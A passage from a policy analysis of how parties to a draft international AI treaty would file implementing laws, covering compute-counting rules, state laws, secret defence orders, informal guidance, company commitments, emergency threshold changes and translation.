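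The draft may also have a gap, because it limits the compute used in each run rather than the total used on a model. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then improve it in three further runs of 9 × 10²² each. No run would exceed its own limit (10²⁴ for the first and 10²³ for the later ones), but the total would be 1.17 × 10²⁴. The developer would need inspectors' approval for all four runs, and they could refuse the last, but counting the total, as the EU and California do, would be safer than relying on inspectors to notice.

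Writing only "10²⁴" on a form would hide all these differences. The treaty should set a counting rule and require each government to explain any departure from it.

### State laws in a federation

If the United States filed only federal texts, the other parties would not see the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Other federations would have similar gaps. Of the mapping's 25 Australian provisions on testing and verification, 13 came from the state of New South Wales.

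The WTO's agreement on product rules requires members to give notice of rules made by governments directly below the national level, unless those rules are substantially the same as national rules the member has already reported. The law-sharing clause could use the same exception to reduce filings from countries with dozens of states or provinces.

The US government might be reluctant to send laws it opposes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The clause could make the duty easier to accept by stating that filing a law does not imply that the national government considers it valid. The government should also have to update the form if a court suspends the law, since an outsider reading only the statute would think it was still in force.

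State laws can help carry out a treaty but are not enough on their own, because a developer banned from large training runs in California could move them to Texas. The form therefore needs to show where each law applies, so that readers do not mistake three strict state laws for a national ban.

### Secret orders and unwritten guidance

Some rules on military AI will be secret, and a treaty that demanded their full text would probably deter governments from joining. Schwab and colleagues excluded defence because such rules are often unpublished, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether they exist.

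The law-sharing clause requires only the date, subject and issuing authority of each withheld text. Inspectors could then ask the defence ministry about a listed order without reading it. But the list would not expose a government that left an order off it, as the Soviet leadership would surely have done with the orders that created Biopreparat. The ban on using withheld texts to permit forbidden runs is meant only to stop an honest government from treating its secrecy exemption as permission.

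Other rules have force without being written as commands. A Japanese expert told the mapping team that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The expert cited guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers that did not name a supplier, though everyone knew which one the ministry meant. The clause covers general written instructions, so Japan would have to file the guidance, but a foreign reader would still see a polite recommendation. The form could ask whether companies face practical consequences for ignoring guidance, such as losing government contracts, though the answer would be harder to verify than a fine in a statute.

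### Company commitments

Several AI developers have published promises about how they will test their models and when they will stop. A government with no binding law might want to file these promises instead. The parties should not accept them as an implementing law, because a company can usually change or abandon its own policy.

Governments sometimes help write commitments that only some companies accept. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models explains in detail how to assess systemic risks, but binds only the companies that sign it. Canada also has a voluntary code, and an expert there told the mapping team that it has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

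A law can make a company's promise enforceable. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows a penalty if they do not follow it. A foreign government therefore needs to read the framework as well as the law. The technical body could keep such documents in an annex to the legal file, with the company's name, the date and the law that sets the penalty. Promises with no penalty could go in a separate list so that readers do not confuse them with legislation.

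### Thresholds that change faster than statutes

The draft agreement allows the head of its technical body to change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the United States and China approve it for longer. Governments can rarely change domestic laws that fast. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament, but the Parliament and the Council of the EU then normally have three months to object. California's legislature would have to amend the state's statute to change its threshold.

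If the technical body lowered the ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²³ on 1 March 2029, a company in Morland could start a run of 7 × 10²³ the next day. The run would break the treaty, but if Morland's statute still contained the old threshold, prosecutors could not charge anyone. The emergency change might expire before parliament amended the law.

Governments could avoid this by letting a minister change the threshold by order, or by writing the statute to refer to whatever threshold is in force under the agreement. Some constitutions restrict the second method because it lets an outside body change domestic criminal law. The form should therefore state who can change the threshold and how many days that takes. The technical body would then know, before any emergency, which countries could not follow a sudden reduction.

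### Translation

The EU publishes its laws in 24 official languages, so its filing would need no new English translation. Most governments would have more to translate. The EU's AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and translating the whole text into Chinese would cost much more than translating only the few articles on general-purpose models. Parties could first translate the one-page form and the provisions it cites, then translate the rest only if another party asked.

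Translation errors can change what the numbers on the form mean. For example, a translator has to decide whether a term for "training" covers only the first long run or also later fine-tuning, and a wrong choice could move a model across a threshold. The mapping team's method of translating a text back into its original language would catch some of these errors. The surest check is for the authority that enforces the law to approve the translated counting rule before the government files it.
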